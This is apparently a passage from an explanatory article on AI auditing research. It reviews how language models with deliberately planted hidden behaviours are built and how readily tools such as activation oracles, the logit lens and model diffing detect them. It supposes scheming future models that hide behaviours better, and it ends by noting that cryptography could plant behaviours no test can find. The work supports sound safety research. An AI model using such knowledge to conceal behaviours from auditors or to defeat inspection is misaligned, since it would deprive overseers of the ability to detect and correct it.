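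In the same discussion, another group described a tool that exploits such leaks. The model organism writes many completions, and a program ranks them by how much less probable they are under a trusted reference model than under the organism. An auditor who sees the top of the list identifies the behaviour in 73 percent of AuditBench cases on average, compared with 58 percent for the best tool in the original tests. The group regards this as a problem with the test cases, because it doesn't expect a deceptive future model to leak this way.

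### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If the planting method affects how readable a behaviour is, the same behaviour should be easier to find in some models than in others. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless behaviours: believing false claims about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military matters.

They planted each one separately with three kinds of training: example conversations, synthetic documents, and preference training, which shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to favour one over the other. They used each kind both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

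A seventh method, integrated training, plants the behaviour without a separate training step. The developers of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, published all its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could rerun its original preference training with altered data. According to their summary of the first results, less than 2.5 percent of the altered data concerned the planted behaviour. The model therefore learns the behaviour alongside everything else this stage teaches.

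A model that mentions submarines more often might be easier to interpret for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the different versions showed each behaviour about equally often when a prompt called for it. Nearly all versions had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On other prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14 percent of replies on average. They trained 61 models in total, including repeat runs and models built from Gemma 3 1B.

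They made another 96 models by distillation, in which a clean student model learns from the replies of a teacher model that already has the behaviour. Some teachers were among the 61, while others had the behaviour only because of an instruction in their prompt. Teacher and student always had different architectures, because closely related models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them, as happened with the cat lover's lists of numbers.

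The table gives the average accuracy of an investigator that used an activation oracle. The oracle read the differences between each model and its original on prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
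| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers with separate preference training | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

The 41.1 percent average includes the integrated models, so the other methods averaged more. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that synthetic documents and conversations have an unnatural style that leaves its own traces in a model trained on them. A student model may lack these traces because it is trained only on the teacher's ordinary replies.

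Apart from the low scores for integrated and distilled models, there were few regularities. The ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool, and sometimes the model (OLMo or Gemma). Even rewriting the training data for the submarine behaviour made that behaviour harder to find with the logit lens and steering, although it appeared as often as before. These differences probably weren't due to chance, since reordering the training data barely changed the scores. But that check covered only the baking models, most of which were already hard to read.

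The oracle and the logit lens also generally did better with the differences between the trained and original models' activations than with the trained model's activations alone. For the Italian food models, the oracle's scores without the original model were roughly the same for every training method, and large gaps between methods appeared only when it could compare the two models. A ranking of test cases by difficulty may therefore not hold for an auditor who doesn't have the original model.

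### Harder does not mean more realistic

Integrated training is arguably realistic because it copies part of a real training process. Distillation is less clearly realistic, since it is still a separate round of training on one behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled models as hard test cases that take few resources to make, but a test can be unrealistically hard.

A planted case could be too hard because the model is damaged, so a tool that fails on it might still work on a healthy model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from the Lottery study. The logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities. The rank correlation between its success and the model's score was 0.76 for a general knowledge test and 0.61 for a conversation test.

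Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in decision-making models from an earlier benchmark, Pando. They gave 80 of these models preference training, which repaired much of the damage to their conversation and written reasoning. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

They also trained medical models with a bias about patients' sex, age or race, and here the relationship depended on the bias. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the sex bias in models that conversed better (−0.40). So no simple correction would turn a score on planted cases into an estimate for undamaged models.

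### A conflict over unrelated data

Minder and colleagues reasoned that if the constant signal comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. They kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 pages of web text made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of synthetic and web text, none of their agents averaged above a grade of 2. The conference abstract says that mixing is "enough to remove this bias", while the revised paper says that it mostly removes the bias and that other problems could remain.

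Szablewski and colleagues found no such pattern, although they used as much unrelated data as planted data. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. For students, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points when their teachers had trained on conversations and raised it by 9.8 points when their teachers had trained on documents.

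Part of the conflict may come from how strongly the models had learned their behaviours. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most clearly in the Llama model, where the traces vanished fastest. The traces could therefore have become harder to read partly because the behaviour was weaker. Szablewski and colleagues ruled this out by adjusting the training until mixed and unmixed models showed the behaviour equally often, but the extra training this required could have restored some of the trace.

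The tools also differ. Minder and colleagues relied on decoding and steering. The Lottery result closest to theirs, from the logit lens, suggested that mixed models are harder to read, but many of those scores were too low to distinguish from noise, and there was too little steering data to settle the matter. The unrelated data may also have contributed, since one of the Lottery's sources contained many duplicates. Running both sets of tools on the same models at several strengths of the behaviour would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

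Mixing can also do harm. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, adding chat data made a medical model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. One data set was full of formatted lists, and models trained on it used bullet points in 11 percent of their reasoning, up from 1.5 percent. The medical models had almost no readable trace in their activations before mixing, so there was little for the chat data to remove.

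### Why a crib need not be typical

The phrase "Quiet night" came from the German traffic that codebreakers were attacking, and the message containing it shared a key with the day's other messages. It could therefore help to decrypt those messages even if they were very different, so codebreakers didn't have to ask whether it was typical.

A planted behaviour has no such link to an unplanted one in another model. An auditor who relies on results from planted cases is generalising from a sample to a larger group. The Arcadia team describes model organisms as samples in this sense. For a property such as secret loyalty, the larger group is all models that have it, including models that don't exist yet, and researchers draw a sample by choosing a base model, a data set and a training method. They can't sample the whole group at random, as a pollster could, because some of the models haven't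 been built.

Adding more planted cases doesn't solve this. If a tool finds the behaviour in 90 of 100 planted cases, its true success rate on such cases is probably between about 83 and 94 percent. Testing ten thousand cases would narrow that range to about one percentage point, but the result would still be a success rate on planted cases. That rate applies to other models only if the way a behaviour arose doesn't affect how readable it is, and the Lottery results are direct evidence that it does.

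The choice of test cases can change how much evidence an audit provides. Suppose an activation oracle never raises a false alarm and finds nothing in a new model. If it detects hidden behaviours 41.1 percent of the time, as with the Lottery's trained models, this clean result divides the odds of such a behaviour by 1/0.589, or about 1.7, which is 2.3 decibans on Turing's scale. If the integrated models are a better guide, it divides them by only 1.12, or half a deciban. An auditor who instead used the agent with activation differences and trusted its 91 percent detection rate would divide the odds by 11, or about 10 decibans. The first two figures would do little to reassure a worried developer, while the last might persuade the developer to release the model.

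Planted behaviours may also respond differently to the audit itself. Some auditing methods train the model further to make it reveal what it is hiding. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that this training can accidentally erase the planted deception. The auditor then sees a model that no longer deceives and concludes that the method worked. A behaviour more deeply ingrained by the model's training might survive the same treatment.

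### The case for planted behaviours

The best defence of planted cases is that the models auditors most need to understand don't exist yet. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a forum post, argues that future systems will be harder to evaluate, more aware of their situation and possibly scheming against their developers. Model organisms may resemble those systems more than today's ordinary models do. For example, starting a model's reply for it often reveals secrets now, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. Researchers can test this today by teaching a model organism about the trick, either in its prompt or with synthetic documents.

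This argument justifies a planted case that isolates one predicted difference, such as knowledge of a particular trick. The result would show whether that knowledge is enough to defeat the method, but not how often the method works on future models, which will differ from the test model in many other ways.

Despite their warning, Cloud and Slocum give three more reasons to keep using narrow training. If researchers understand why something happens, they can predict where else it will happen. Some deployed models have had narrow training, since companies such as OpenAI let customers train a model on their own data. And a scheming model might be preoccupied with its scheme even in unrelated situations, which would make the prominence of planted behaviours realistic. Nobody knows whether it would be, so this third reason supports including some narrowly trained model organisms but not relying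 on them.

How much realism matters also depends on the purpose. A commenter on the Arcadia team's note argued that most of the supposedly damaged models still work well enough as assistants, and that behaviours which appear too easily are a problem mainly for testing audits. A researcher who wants to know whether bad financial advice can make a model misbehave elsewhere doesn't need the cause to be hidden.

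*On model organisms*, an essay by another Arcadia researcher, compares AuditBench's models to mice that biologists breed to develop cancer. The mice are typically young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old, with weakened immune systems, so a treatment that works on the mice may fail on the patients. The essay reserves the term "model organism" for models that have gone through a realistic training process. It also notes that AI researchers have an advantage over biologists. If they suspect that a company's training causes some problem, they can, with enough money, build something like that training process and see whether the problem appears.

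### Rules for building test cases

A tool's score on any single model organism means little by itself. Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark developers to plant each behaviour in several ways and in more than one base model, and to include integrated and distilled versions. They also want developers to make the versions show the behaviour equally often, or at least to report how often each one does.

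Wang and colleagues add that developers should compare each organism with its original model on general knowledge, conversation and written reasoning, and check whether the activations reveal the behaviour. Most published organisms come with only some of these checks. Wang and colleagues also recommend preference training, which damaged their medical models less than training on target answers did.

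To repair remaining damage, they move the finished weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W(original) + qW(trained)

The value q sets how much of its new training the model keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. In one medical model with a bias about age, the biased answer appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and its rate fell below the required level only at 0.6 or lower. As q decreased, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered towards the original model's level. But averaging weights may not remove the signal that Minder and colleagues detected. In a discussion of their early results, one of them expected averaging to act like shorter training, which weakens the signal but doesn't remove its cause, which is that all the training data covers a single subject.

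Advice on adding unrelated data is contradictory. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible without losing the behaviour, while Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. These recommendations address different faults, so a developer could measure both the activations and the written reasoning before deciding. Measuring is also useful because mixing sometimes made a behaviour easier to find in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

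Wang and colleagues and the Arcadia team both worry that developers will tune their model organisms to score well on tests of realism without making them more realistic. The Arcadia team would rather change how the organisms are made, by imitating the training that companies actually use and by shaping a model's motives and letting the behaviour follow from them.

Benchmarks should also include audits without a reference model, because many auditors won't have one. Szablewski and colleagues have started to look for versions of model diffing that don't need a safe original. None of these rules covers someone who sets out to defeat inspection, and in theory cryptography can be used to plant behaviours that no efficient test can find.
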